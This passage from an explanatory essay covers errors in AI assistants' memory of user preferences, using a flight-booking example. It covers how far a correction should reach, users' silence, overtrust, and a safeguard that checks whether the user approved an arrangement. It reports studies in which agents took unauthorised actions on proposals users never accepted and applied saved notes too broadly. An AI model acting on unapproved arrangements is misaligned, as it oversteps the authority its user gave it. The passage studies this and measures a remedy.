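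Jiang and colleagues conclude that when an error is consistent throughout an assistant's memory, finding it probably requires a signal from outside that memory. For a note about someone's values, that signal would usually have to come from the person.

### How far a correction should reach

When the woman objects to a Denver itinerary because the assistant paid too much to save an hour, she may mean this flight, all flights to Denver or every trip she takes. The right reading depends on which of these the error affects. Suppose that ten of her next 100 one-hour bookings are to Denver, and the assistant lowers its figure by $6 either for those ten or for all 100.

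| Where the $6 error is | No correction | Denver only | Every trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all 100 bookings | +$600 | +$540 | $0 |
| In the Denver bookings only | +$60 | $0 | −$540 |

If the error is in every booking, correcting only the Denver bookings leaves 90% of it in place. She may also think she has dealt with it, because the flights she complained about are now right. If the error was only in the Denver bookings, correcting every trip replaces a $60 error with a shared error of $540 in the opposite direction.

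The value actually lost is smaller. By the earlier formula, which assumed evenly spread prices, a $6 error costs her 18 cents a booking, so either mistake about the scope costs $16.20 over 90 bookings. Because the two mistakes are equally bad here, the assistant should choose whichever scope is more likely if it has no further information. It could also ask her. A minute of her time is worth about 67 cents, so a one-minute question that settles the matter is worth asking whenever the chance of choosing the wrong scope is more than about 4%.

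Current agents don't handle scope reliably. Chen and colleagues also wrote scenarios in which the user accepts a proposal but limits it to a certain situation. The agent should then act in that situation and ask in any other. The best combination of model and memory got both right in only 43% of cases. Explicit instructions about when to act didn't consistently help. They made Qwen3.8-Flash slightly better at distinguishing accepted proposals from ignored ones but slightly worse at respecting limits.

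Experiments by Mao and colleagues suggest that agents tend to apply saved notes too broadly. When follow-up questions were about a different subject from the original claim, agents that had saved the claim relied on it in 43.4% of runs, compared with 17.8% for agents that hadn't. An assistant could apply a correction too broadly in the same way if it stored the correction as an ordinary note. After being told to spend less on work flights, it might start choosing slower trains for family visits.

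TellOnce deals with this by taking a correction's scope from the user's words. A correction that applies to one task does not become a lasting rule, and one whose scope remains unclear stays inactive. This avoids creating new shared errors, but "you paid too much for that" would probably stay inactive, leaving the old error uncorrected. The published violation rates can't show whether TellOnce gets this balance right, because they count the preferences an assistant broke. They wouldn't include a rule applied where it didn't belong unless it broke some other preference.

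### Whether anyone looks

All of these corrections begin with someone noticing a problem, but people often let an assistant's suggestions pass without comment. In WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, Chen and colleagues found that users gave no response to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly. The agents they tested behaved much the same in both cases. An assistant that took silence as approval would therefore be right fairly often, which makes the habit harder to break.

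Silence is particularly weak evidence about small errors. Suppose the woman reads one itinerary in ten closely and notices half of the wrong bookings she reads. If 6% of bookings are wrong, the chance that she objects to any given booking is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.06, or 0.3%. Over 100 bookings, the chance that she never complains is 74%. If the assistant began with even odds that its figure was right, then after 100 bookings without a complaint it should still think there is a 43% chance that the figure is wrong.

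Correcting the assistant could also lead her to check it less often. Someone who has just fixed an assistant's notes, or helped to write its rules, might reasonably feel that it now understands her. If she cut the error from $6 to $3 but then checked one booking in 20 instead of one in ten, the earlier rule for the number of checks implies that she would need about 1,280 bookings to detect the remaining error, compared with about 160 for the original error at the original rate. This would be overtrust (more confidence in the assistant than its accuracy justifies), even though the assistant had improved.

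The assistant can also ask before it acts on a doubtful note, a safeguard that doesn't rely on her looking at what it has stored. Chen and colleagues built an add-on that records who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, then checks this record before any action with real consequences. With LangMem as the memory system, the add-on cut the rate of unauthorised actions from 30% to 9% with DeepSeek-Flash and from 44% to 8% with Qwen3.8-Flash.

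Asking too often can cost more than the error it prevents. If the travel assistant took a minute of her time before each of 100 bookings to confirm how much she values an hour, it would use about $67 worth of her time to prevent an $18 loss. Asking once, when it first uses the note, would cost 67 cents.
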